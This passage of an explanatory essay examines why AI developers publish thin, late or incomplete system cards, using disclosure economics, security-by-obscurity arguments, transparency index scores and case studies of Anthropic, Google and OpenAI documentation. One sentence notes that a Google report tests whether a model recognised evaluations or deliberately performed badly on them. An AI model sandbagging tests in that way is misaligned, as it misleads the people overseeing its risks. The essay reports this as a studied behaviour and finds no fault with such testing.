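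Anthropic has nevertheless promised to publish more. It will issue risk reports every three to six months, a schedule close to the one Greenblatt proposed, and will still publish system cards with new models. It intends the reports to be "direct, candid, and informative", and will mark every redaction and try to give a brief reason for it. If a report covers a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and the redactions would prevent readers from judging its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic.

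Anthropic gives a further reason for candour in an appendix on competitors. By investing in "legible demonstrations" that they take safety seriously, developers may avoid an accidental race to the bottom. A company that can see its rivals being careful has less reason to cut corners for fear of falling behind. This would work even if no customer read a card, as long as rivals believed what they read.

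### Why buyers should distrust silence

Economists have a stronger argument, in which developers would publish even if nobody admired them for it. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) showed that a seller who can prove any true claim ends up revealing everything, a result economists call unravelling.

Suppose developers' safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each developer knows its own quality and can prove it by publishing its test results. Buyers can't see quality themselves, so they value a silent developer at the average quality of all silent developers. While nobody publishes, that average is 0.5. A developer with a quality of 0.8 can raise its value from 0.5 to 0.8 by publishing, and every other developer above 0.5 would also gain by publishing.

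Once the developers above 0.5 have published, only those between 0 and 0.5 remain silent, and buyers lower their valuation of them to the new average, 0.25. A developer at 0.3 benefited from silence when buyers valued it at 0.5, but now it does better to publish. So does every other silent developer above 0.25, and when they publish, the average among those still silent falls again.

| Round | Quality of silent developers | Buyers' valuation of silence | Who publishes next |
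|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 to 0.125 |

After ten rounds, fewer than one developer in a thousand is still silent. The rounds only make the logic easier to follow, since buyers and developers could work it out at once. If every developer below some level *t* stayed silent, buyers would value them at *t*/2, and those between *t*/2 and *t* would gain by publishing, so the only stable value of *t* is 0. Buyers then treat silence as proof that a developer is at the lowest level or, in the terms of *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), give it the lowest possible price.

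Developers as a group gain nothing from publishing in this example. Their average value is 0.5 whether all stay silent or all publish, so the better half gains what the worse half loses. The developer at 0.3 would have preferred that nobody had started publishing. It publishes because staying silent would now be even worse for it, and after that it can raise its value only by becoming safer.

The result needs strong assumptions. Developers have to lose nothing by publishing, and what they publish has to be true. Buyers have to know that the evidence exists and conclude that a developer is hiding it for a reason. When Google delayed the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, buyers could know that evidence existed, because Google had said it tested the model. By this logic, customers should have assumed the worst until the card came out. With GPT-5.4 Pro, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had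 separate results to publish.

The same reasoning applies to gaps within a card. Google DeepMind ran extra cybersecurity tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash and reported only that the model stayed below the critical level. A reader who follows the theory should suspect that the model came close, because a comfortable margin would have been worth publishing. In real markets, however, unravelling is often incomplete, and *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) cites selectively written model cards as an example.

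### What secrecy protects

A developer may reply that detail about a model's weaknesses helps attackers. Computer security specialists have argued about this for decades, and most now think that secrecy protects a system less than its owner expects. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces this view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy got hold of the system. Claude Shannon later said more bluntly that "the enemy knows the system being used."

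Hall and colleagues concede that hiding the details of a well-built system can make it somewhat harder to attack, but they object to secrecy as the main defence. An attacker may still find an unpublished flaw, and the system's owner may feel safe enough to leave it unfixed. Secrecy also keeps out people who would have reported the flaw. That is why many companies now pay outsiders to find bugs, and why the American standards agency NIST requires fully public designs in its competitions for new encryption methods.

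Security researchers also have a way to publish without arming attackers. They usually tell the system's owner first, allow time for a fix and then tell the public. AI developers could likewise describe jailbreaks in the system card once they had countered them. Hall and colleagues would also like clearer statements of what a system does not protect against. A system card could list untested risks, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its statement on Claude Opus 4.6.

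These habits depend on people who look for faults and a company willing to fix them. Hall and colleagues note that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage this research, and that some researchers have been told to redact their findings. A serious fault in a model can also be harder to fix than an ordinary software bug, because the developer may have to retrain the model or add a filter that people can get around.

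Hall and colleagues think companies generally lack incentives to be transparent and users create little demand for transparency, so they suggest that legal or regulatory intervention could help. Their argument for openness is a good answer to a developer that cites security as a reason for a thin card, but they don't claim or show that the developer would profit from a detailed one.

### OpenAI's child-safety classifier

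On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a system that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Companies had long used such classifiers to find images that no one had reported before, but there was almost no public evidence of how well they worked. ROOST, a non-profit that builds free safety software, worked with OpenAI on the launch. Its *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) called the card the first for any classifier of this kind.

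François and colleagues had explained in April why nobody had published one. Fewer than five such classifiers were on the market, so buyers had little choice and suppliers felt little pressure. Companies also didn't want to release imperfect figures without a competitor's to compare them with, a "tragedy of first movers". Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, add that companies fear criticism and even legal liability.

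OpenAI published much that critics could use against it. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3 per cent of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups in the card. It missed images of Black children between two and a half and four times as often as images of children in those groups. OpenAI also reported weaker results for the youngest children and acknowledged that it had not tested video.

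Rodriguez and colleagues credited OpenAI for exposing the racial gap and called on it to investigate the cause and show improvement. They also explained how safety teams could use the card to set detection thresholds and decide when a person should check an image. This response fits the trust argument, but it came from a friendly audience. Several reviewers had publicly asked for such cards, and one, Camille François, is ROOST's president. OpenAI also gives the classifier away to approved organizations, so it risked fewer sales than a company that charges for one.

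ROOST's review software, Coop, makes missing documentation more visible. It includes a model card for every outside tool by default, and if the supplier has published nothing, the user sees empty fields. According to the unravelling argument, users should then assume the worst about that supplier. Rodriguez and colleagues instead thought it reasonable to expect similar biases in other classifiers, which makes a competitor that publishes nothing look about as good as OpenAI.

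## The view that disclosure costs more than it returns

OpenAI invited criticism by reporting how often its child-safety classifier missed images of Black children. A company that has published nothing about its own classifier has avoided that criticism. People who hold the third view of safety documentation think the silent company has made no mistake, because its managers concluded that they would lose more than they gained by publishing. On this view, a developer can have plenty of time and a carefully tested model and still do best with a thin card.

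### What a developer loses by publishing

Economists use the term "disclosure cost" for whatever a company loses by publishing information. Part of that cost is the work involved. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) lists independent validation, the redaction of sensitive details and coordination among the expenses of reporting a danger. Developers already run many of the tests to decide whether to release a model, so publishing mainly adds the work of checking, redacting and approving the text.

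Competitors also read safety documentation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that if a company revealed a sudden increase in the computing power it gives to its own AI research, others might race to match it. Developers reserve the right to withhold such information. In one framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer promises to publish evaluations while taking care "to protect commercially sensitive information", but it decides what counts as commercially sensitive.

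Courts and governments may use a company's frank safety documentation against it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which compares 13 companies, notes that reporting risks could increase a company's liability and the chance that injured customers sue. If a company admits that a safeguard often fails, plaintiffs could cite the admission as proof that it knew about the problem. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) lists helping policymakers respond to new risks as one of the main goals of reporting, but a developer may see that response as a threat to its launch.

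The last drawback of disclosure is bad publicity. A weak result is easy to report in a headline without its qualifications. According to the paper on internal deployments, developers will probably hesitate to disclose stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards, although outsiders would most like to see those.

### Benefits that go to other people

A developer could accept all these costs if it received most of the benefit, but much of the benefit goes to others. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Many harms from AI fall on third parties rather than on the developer's customers, as when someone uses a model to make sexual images of a person without consent. Economists call this a market failure because the cost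 of making the product leaves out part of its cost to society.

The same reasoning applies to documents about harm. Suppose an honest account of a model's biological risks costs its developer $3 million and prevents $20 million of expected harm by helping officials and hospitals prepare. If 5 per cent of that harm would have fallen on the developer's customers, the account is worth $1 million to them. Even if they paid the developer the full $1 million, it would lose $2 million by publishing, while society as a whole would gain $17 million.

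Liability law could close some of the gap by making developers pay for harm to strangers. Bengio and colleagues think it is uncertain whether existing law can do this for general-purpose AI. Several companies may share responsibility for one harm, and the harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because developers don't publish full information about how they manage risk. Withholding this information therefore makes it harder to hold a developer responsible, which gives the developer less reason to be careful.

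Customers can't easily supply the missing pressure either. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) pointed out that buyers of AI know little about the harm to expect from it. They could watch for failures after release, but that is a poor method when a failure might be catastrophic or irreversible.

Companies' disclosures fit this account rather well. The transparency index found that companies disclosed less about risks than about capabilities, which help sell their models. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) both tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. Nine published their lists of risk categories, which take little effort to publish and involve no admissions. Companies also disclosed a lot in their terms of use, which can help them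 defend themselves in court.

Haste could explain part of this pattern, since testing for biological risks takes longer than running a coding benchmark. It explains less well why companies that had finished their tests would leave out the results. The four companies that did report faced much the same courts and rivals as the other nine, which is a problem for the simplest form of the cost view.

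### A price on publishing

If publishing costs nothing, silence looks so bad that every developer except the very worst prefers to publish. Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 showed that this result, known as unravelling, fails when publishing is costly. Verrecchia wrote about managers who know something about their company's value, but the same reasoning applies to developers who know how safe their models are.

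Developers' safety quality again runs evenly from 0 to 1, and publishing now costs each of them an amount *c*, measured on the same scale. Suppose that developers with quality above some level *t* publish and the rest stay silent. Buyers can't tell the silent ones apart, so they value each at the average, *t*/2. A developer exactly at *t* gets *t* − *c* if it publishes and *t*/2 if it doesn't. At the dividing line the two must be equal:

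*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

If publishing costs 0.2, the lowest 40 per cent of developers stay silent. A developer that buyers would value at 0.3 if it published would keep 0.1 after the cost, less than the 0.2 it gets by staying silent. One valued at 0.6 would keep 0.4, so it publishes. If publishing costs 0.5, nobody publishes. Buyers then value every developer at 0.5, and even a perfect one would keep 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after publishing, so it would gain nothing.

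| Cost of publishing | Share of developers that stay silent | Buyers' valuation of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | All | 0.5 |

Silence also becomes less damaging as the cost of disclosure rises. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) explains that outsiders can no longer tell whether a silent company is hiding bad news or has good news that isn't good enough to justify the cost. The buyers in this example are fully rational and still can't force the silent developers to disclose.

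The size of *c* depends on how much buyers care about safety, so a developer with quite modest disclosure costs can still be right to say nothing. Suppose disclosure costs $5 million. If the safest developer could earn $100 million more than the least safe one when buyers know which is which, *c* is 0.05 and a tenth of developers stay silent. If the difference is only $10 million, they all do.

Poor tests make silence more attractive. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) cites Verrecchia's 1990 result that companies withhold less when their information is more precise. Suppose a hurried test is only half as informative, so that the best possible result raises buyers' estimate of a developer to 0.75 and the worst lowers it to 0.25. With the same cost of 0.2, the dividing line between silence and disclosure rises to 0.65, because 0.65 − 0.2 equals the average of 0.25 and 0.65. Then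 80 per cent of developers stay silent instead of 40, so short testing windows can reduce disclosure even among developers that finish their tests.

The disclosure model can also explain why some cards are late. Zhu notes that the cost of disclosure may fall with time, and a secret about an AI model's abilities is probably worth less once competitors have used it for a month. If the cost falls from 0.2 at launch to 0.1 some weeks later, developers between 0.2 and 0.4 publish nothing at launch but publish once the cost has fallen. They would wait even if their staff could finish the card by launch.

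Developers as a group still gain nothing from publishing, and now they also bear its cost. Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that they would do better to commit to never publishing. If publishing costs 0.2 and 60 per cent of developers publish, the average loss across all developers is 0.12. Society may still benefit overall, because a fact that loses a developer its lead can be useful to everyone else.

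If cards are thin because disclosure costs developers more than it returns, lowering the cost should help more than praising candour. In the example, halving the cost from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the number of silent developers. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which are legal rules that protect those who report a problem from some of the consequences. They also supported giving full details only to trusted technical bodies, which would keep sensitive results from rivals.

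### Untested models as cover for bad results

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers would withhold information whose release would not hurt their company's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders don't know whether the managers have any information to release. Companies with nothing to report usually can't prove it, so a company with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

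Publishing is free again in this version, but a share *p* of developers have no test results. Their quality is 0.5 on average, since nothing has sorted the good from the bad. The other developers, a share 1 − *p*, have results and hide them if their quality is below *t*. The silent group therefore contains *p* untested developers worth 0.5 on average and (1 − *p*)*t* concealing ones worth *t*/2 on average. A developer exactly at *t* must gain nothing by speaking, so *t* has to equal the average value of the whole silent group:

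*t* = [0.5*p* + (1 − *p*)*t* × *t*/2] ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)*t*].

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

*p*(*t* − ½) + (1 − *p*)*t*²/2 = 0.

If half of developers have no results, *p* is 0.5 and the equation reduces to *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0. Its positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If only a tenth have none, *p* is 0.1, the equation reduces to 9*t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, and *t* is about 0.24. For any *p*, the positive solution is *t* = √*p* ÷ (1 + √*p*).

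| Developers with no results | Those with results hide them below | Share of silent developers that are hiding results |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 90% |

Because of the square root, a few developers who truly have no results make it possible for many more to hide bad ones. When one developer in a hundred has no results, about one in eleven of the others can hide bad ones. Buyers know that nine out of ten silent developers are hiding something, but they can't tell which, so they have to allow for the chance that any one of them has no results.

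Haste and concealment are therefore compatible explanations. If everyone knows that some companies launch before finishing their tests, a company with alarming results can let people assume that it ran out of time too. Kevin Bankston couldn't tell whether Google had skipped tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro or withheld the results. This confusion leads buyers to undervalue companies that are honestly late. In the example where half of developers are untested, the untested developers' average quality is 0.5, but buyers value them at 0.41.

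A developer may also choose whether to test at all. In the same example, an untested developer that tests in private has a 41 per cent chance of a result it will hide, which leaves its value at 0.41, and a 59 per cent chance of one it will publish, worth about 0.71 on average. Testing raises its expected value from 0.41 to 0.59, so it is worthwhile unless it causes a loss of more than about 0.17, for instance by delaying a launch. A company in a tight race could skip the test for that reason alone, which would make it easier for other developers to hide bad results.

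A safe harbour would not address this kind of silence, because publishing does the developer no harm in these cases. Outsiders need to know that a test took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses arrangements in which outside evaluators review a developer from within, and suggests one that would meet this need. The developer could block publication of the findings but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the review. Silence about the findings would then look much worse, because readers would know they existed. However, a developer that expects this might refuse the review.

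Smith thinks disclosure costs explain silence better when managers clearly have the information, and Dye's theory explains it better when outsiders can't be sure they do. By that test, Verrecchia's cost model fits the late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Dye's theory fits the missing card for GPT-5.4 Pro.

### How people read silence

Both models assume that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in the laboratory. In a simple two-player game, a sender chose whether to reveal information, and a receiver then had to act. Players earned cash, partly based on their decisions. The researchers also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and receivers what they believed about the withheld information.

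In a game of this kind, the sender might see a number from 1 to 5, which they can reveal or keep quiet about but can't lie about. The sender earns more when the receiver guesses high, and the receiver earns more by guessing accurately. A sender with a 2 does better to reveal it if receivers respond to silence by guessing 1, as the unravelling argument predicts, but does better to keep quiet if they usually guess 2.5.

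Jin and colleagues found that senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when information was withheld, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were right on average, so withholding was a sensible choice.

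Leniency works like a disclosure cost in the 0-to-1 example. Suppose buyers value silence at 0.1 more than they should. Even if publishing is free, the dividing line is where *t* = *t*/2 + 0.1, so the lowest 20 per cent stay silent. If publishing also costs 0.2, 60 per cent stay silent, compared with 40 per cent without the leniency.

A bank choosing an AI supplier is in a very different position from a participant in a computer laboratory, and it can hire people to question what suppliers leave out. The finding about feedback is harder to dismiss. Receivers can learn to distrust silence if they repeatedly find out what it concealed. But someone who buys a model with an undocumented biological risk may never find out about it, because the harm is rare and would probably fall on somebody else.

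### What the models leave out

Both models assume that whatever a company publishes is true. Smith suggests that audits or the threat of lawsuits may ensure this, but outsiders audit few system cards in any depth. A developer can also publish something true but vague. Suppose a developer's quality is 0.3 and it says only that its quality is above 0.1. A suspicious reader assumes the developer would have claimed more if it could, and values it at 0.1. A trusting reader takes the average of everything above 0.1, which is 0.55. Google DeepMind's statement that Gemini 3.5 Flash "remains below the cyber CCL" is of this kind, and with trusting readers it may serve the company better than a number would.

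The fixed cost is also unrealistic, as critics of Verrecchia's model have long complained, because lawsuits and headlines hurt most when the results are bad. Suppose the cost of publishing falls evenly from 1 for a developer with the worst results to 0 for one with perfect results. A fixed cost equal to the average, 0.5, would keep every developer silent, but with the varying cost the best third publish. That looks more like the actual industry, where some developers publish a good deal.

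A system card also has several audiences, and the same fact can please one and alarm another. A high score in virology may attract a drug company, worry a government and show a rival what is possible. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which very good news prompts an outside party to act against the company. In some of its outcomes, companies disclose only middling results and withhold both the worst and the best. A developer facing that risk might describe a fairly capable AI model in detail and say much less about an extraordinary one.

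Companies disclose more bad news than these theories predict. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that voluntary disclosure models could not explain how often managers issue unfavorable forecasts. Managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear lawsuits if they delay. Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which would be odd if only the price on launch day mattered. This is a serious objection to the view that silence is the sensible default, though it applies mainly to companies that expect people to remember how they behaved.

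The models also represent a company as a single decision-maker. Safety researchers may want to publish a result that lawyers want to remove, and a card may be thin because the lawyers got their way. The researchers can also resign, or talk to reporters, as people familiar with OpenAI's testing did in 2025. A developer whose staff might contradict it has to consider the risk of a leak when deciding whether to stay silent, and neither Verrecchia's model nor Dye's includes that risk.

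## Whether more time would produce better documents

If developers publish thin system cards mainly because they run out of time, companies with similar schedules should publish similar cards, and postponing a launch should lead to a fuller card. If they prefer to publish less, cards should differ more by company than by schedule, and gaps should remain long after launch. The public record fits the second explanation better for much of what is missing, though not all of it.

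### Similar schedules, different cards

Page counts that circulated in July 2026 were 319 for Claude Fable 5, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. The count for Fable 5 is right. A blogger's review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives the same figure for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). That document also covers Mythos 5, a version of the model with fewer safeguards. The Gemini count depends on whether it includes the separate report where Google DeepMind puts its full results on severe risks.

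Anthropic's card is dated 9 June 2026, and OpenAI published its first card for GPT-5.6 on 26 June. The two companies were racing each other, yet Anthropic's card was about four times as long as OpenAI's.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have had a lighter release schedule either. It released seven models between April and September 2026, while the Free Systems index lists only two from Google DeepMind for the whole year. The index is incomplete (Gemini 3.5 Flash is missing, for instance), so Google released more models than it shows. Still, if frequent releases made cards thin, Anthropic's should be among the thinnest.

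| Model | Length of main document | When it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 pages | April 2025, 22 days after launch |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 120 pages | May 2025, at launch |
| Claude Fable 5 | 319 pages | June 2026, at launch |
| GPT-5.6 | 77 pages | First version June 2026, before general release |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 28,000 words | September 2026, at launch |
| Gemini 4 Argon | More than 90 pages | October 2026, the month of general release |

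Anthropic's system cards also grew longer while its releases became more frequent. Willison (2025), in *System Card*, noted that the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier. In September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with another card of over 200 pages (*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*).

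People who blame haste can answer that a company with frequent releases gets better at writing cards. Anthropic's summary of the Fable 5.1 results lists four cybersecurity tests, three of which also appear in the Fable 5 card, so staff could run those tests again and update the text. Reusing tests and text probably saves Anthropic a lot of work, but other developers could do the same. That suggests a developer can fit a long card into a short schedule if it has already invested in the tests and the people.

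### Why length is a poor measure

A card may be long because it includes material that has little to do with severe risks. In the 319-page card for Fable 5, Anthropic devotes 119 pages to alignment and 56 to the model's scores on ordinary tasks such as coding and finance. Another 34 cover model welfare (whether the model has interests that deserve moral consideration), and an appendix adds nine pages of answers from welfare interviews.

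The gap between developers can be much smaller on the risks that safety frameworks treat as most urgent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 12 pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, while the Fable 5 card has 16 on chemical and biological threats. The two companies give about the same space to hacking ability, seven pages and eight. Google also spends 15 pages on harmful manipulation, while Anthropic spends about one on influence campaigns.

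Much of a long card may be familiar to anyone who read the last one. The reviewer of the Fable 5 card had read "very similar documents" for three earlier models and skipped what had changed little. That is sensible with a 319-page card, but most readers can't tell in advance which parts are new.

A long document can still be rushed. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected figures labeled with the wrong model's name in three sections. It also rewrote its description of one safeguard because it had changed how the safeguard worked in the meantime.

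A short document can leave out things that would take almost no time to add. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google's report on Gemini 3 didn't name the outside organizations that had tested the model, so readers couldn't ask them to confirm even the basic facts. A lack of time can't explain that omission, but the testers may have wanted to stay anonymous, or a contract may have required it.

### Results that outsiders can't check

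Whether someone outside the company can check the results is a better measure than length. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to the centre's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results.

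The researchers give four reasons. Some results depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, some on proprietary methods, some on very large computing budgets and some on settings that customers can't use through the API. The researchers found similar practices across the industry, but they rated Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for comparing its models with competitors' and for disclosing contamination, where test questions get into a model's training data and inflate its scores.

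Extra weeks before launch would remove few of these obstacles. Anthropic would need some time to tidy up its testing software for publication, but it would also have to be willing to share it with rivals. Universities would still lack the computing budget of an AI company.

Simula also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data. The company was publishing longer cards than ever, so it probably didn't drop those details for lack of time. Simula doesn't establish the reason.

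Safety precautions can make checking harder too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how the safeguards on Fable 5 interfered with outside evaluations. When evaluators tested the model through the API, questions that triggered a safeguard were refused. In Anthropic's coding tool, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered those questions instead, and evaluators had to search separate logs to find out which model had produced each answer. They couldn't test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had given it only to selected partners. Anthropic had good reason to restrict a model with fewer safeguards against hacking and biological misuse, but the restriction prevents the public from checking the model's scores.

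### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest comparison of developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, which scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The latest edition, from December 2025, has 34 indicators on what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its use after release. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. It asked each to submit a report on its own practices, and gathered the information itself for six that didn't.

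The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, scored 14. Among companies scored in both of the last two editions, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google six and Anthropic five.

The fall in the average score exaggerates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the indicators for the first time and made several stricter. The team also added four companies, which averaged about 22 points. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. But companies were less willing to take part, and the share that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74 per cent to 30 per cent.

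Indicators that require no testing are a good way to check whether lack of time explains poor documentation. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the group of indicators covering basic model information, such as the model's size and architecture. Every developer knows these facts long before launch and could publish them in an afternoon. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top three companies, published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it then stopped. Companies that withhold such facts do so by choice, reasonable or not, rather than for lack of time.

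*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* concludes that scores mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency. It also finds that companies that prepared their own reports and worked with the index's team to improve them scored considerably higher.

That conclusion is stronger for basic facts than for safety tests. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and aren't racing to release the most capable model, so they may have more time as well as more willingness. The five companies in the Frontier Model Forum, which do compete at or near the front, all scored in the middle. Anthropic was one of them, despite publishing a 120-page card that May. Its staff also left it to the index team to prepare the company's report, which could reflect limited time, limited interest or both.

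### Gemini 3.5 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

A delayed launch should be the best test, because it gives the same company more time. In May 2026 Google said it would release Gemini 3.5 Pro the following month, but by July it was well behind schedule. PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that attributed the delay to weak coding ability, the many layers of people involved in preparing a release, and rival groups inside Google building their own coding tools.

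Google never released the model. Instead, it gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September, nearly a year after Gemini 3, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for everyone on 13 October, and Google published a safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the same day.

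The safety report on Argon is much fuller than Google's earlier documents. It runs past 90 pages, with separate sections on outside testing for biological, cyber and manipulation risks, and another on whether the model recognized tests or deliberately did badly on them. In May, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.5 Flash card gave no figures for severe risks. At first glance, this difference fits the time explanation.

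Other things had also changed. The European Commission had gained the power to fine developers about ten weeks before the general release, and Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing. Argon was also the first of a new generation. In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had said it would publish a detailed technical report "once per model family's release". If Google still followed that policy, Argon would have had a long report and Gemini 3.5 Flash a short one, however long Google waited.

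Fortune reported in 2025 that Kevin Bankston was concerned that, under the policy, Google might stop publishing separate results for versions of a model with extra training in areas such as coding or cybersecurity. These versions can behave quite differently from the original model.

An update to Gemini 3 shows how hard it is to tell whether haste or policy explains gaps in safety documentation. On 12 February 2026 Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode for difficult problems. It scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked Google for new risk evaluations. Google first replied that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied. It later added that it had run further tests, which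 had confirmed that the model was safe to launch.

If that is true, Google had results at launch and didn't publish them. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a card, and Gallagher suspects the new Deep Think had been running on that model all along. In that case, Google may have needed the seven days to finish writing the card, but it gave a different explanation when the watchdog asked.

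Developers choose their launch dates. Mills reports that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because of security issues, so even a company in a close race can hold a model back when it thinks the problem is serious enough. A developer that lacks only time can also publish the missing results after launch. Google has never published a card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and haste can't explain an omission of well over a year.

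### Staff, culture and legal caution

A shortage of staff for safety testing and documentation might look like a shortage of time, but developers don't publish how many people they assign to this work. That number matters more than the size of the company. Google and Meta are among the largest companies in the world, yet Fortune found Meta's card for Llama 4 about as short and sparse as Google's six pages on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Writer and AI21 Labs are tiny by comparison and did much better on the transparency index. A large company may even be slower, because more people have to approve each release.

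Company culture probably explains part of the difference between Anthropic and the rest. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over trust, and its staff expect to see detailed risk reports. But culture is a vague explanation, and it doesn't explain sudden changes well. Of the six companies in all three editions of the transparency index, Meta and OpenAI were the top two in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. New managers, new products or new worries about competitors seem more likely to have caused such a fast drop than a change in employees' values.

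The evidence for legal caution is stronger, at least in one case. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic could have saved time by submitting its existing policy, but it did extra work to produce a less detailed document. The obvious difference was that a state could enforce the new one. However, the long Fable 5 system card, a different kind of document, came out after the law took effect, so legal caution hasn't made all of Anthropic's documents thin.

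Frameworks are also useful because a developer can write one without a finished model to test. According to Gallagher, xAI's first draft in February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, and the company published a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. A last-minute test result could not have delayed it that long. xAI may still have had too few people to write it, or may have put them on other work.

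### Data that would settle the question

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from missing records. For each model, a developer could publish when testers first got a checkpoint, when they received the final version, when each test ended, when lawyers approved the card and when the model launched. Outside testers could supply some of these dates if their contracts allowed it. Researchers could then check whether a company's cards are fuller when testers had more time. Comparing cards from the same company would remove most of the differences in culture and staff.

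A list of planned tests, showing which ones the developer finished before launch, would help even more. Suppose a developer planned 40 tests and published results from 15. More time would have added little to the card if the developer had finished the other 25 before launch, but might have added a good deal if it never ran them. The list could leave out the results, so it would give attackers and competitors little to use.

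Staff hours would show whether a company had too few people or assigned them to other things. The figures would have to separate testing, writing and approval, because delays in each call for different remedies. A company with a backlog of tests needs more testers or a later launch, while one whose finished draft waits three weeks for approval needs fewer approvers. A record of every passage cut from a draft, with the reason, would also help. Companies are unlikely to publish it, but an auditor could read it in confidence and report how many cuts the company made for lack of time, for commercial secrecy and on legal advice.

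## Whether safety documentation helps competitors

If an auditor found that a developer had cut a passage for commercial secrecy, they would still have to ask how a competitor could have used it. The passage might have revealed how the developer trained its model, how it tests for danger, how its safeguards work, or simply that a model can now do something new. Some of this information would help a competitor much more than the rest, and a safety report can be useful without including all of it.

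### The GPT-4 report and the kinds of information at stake

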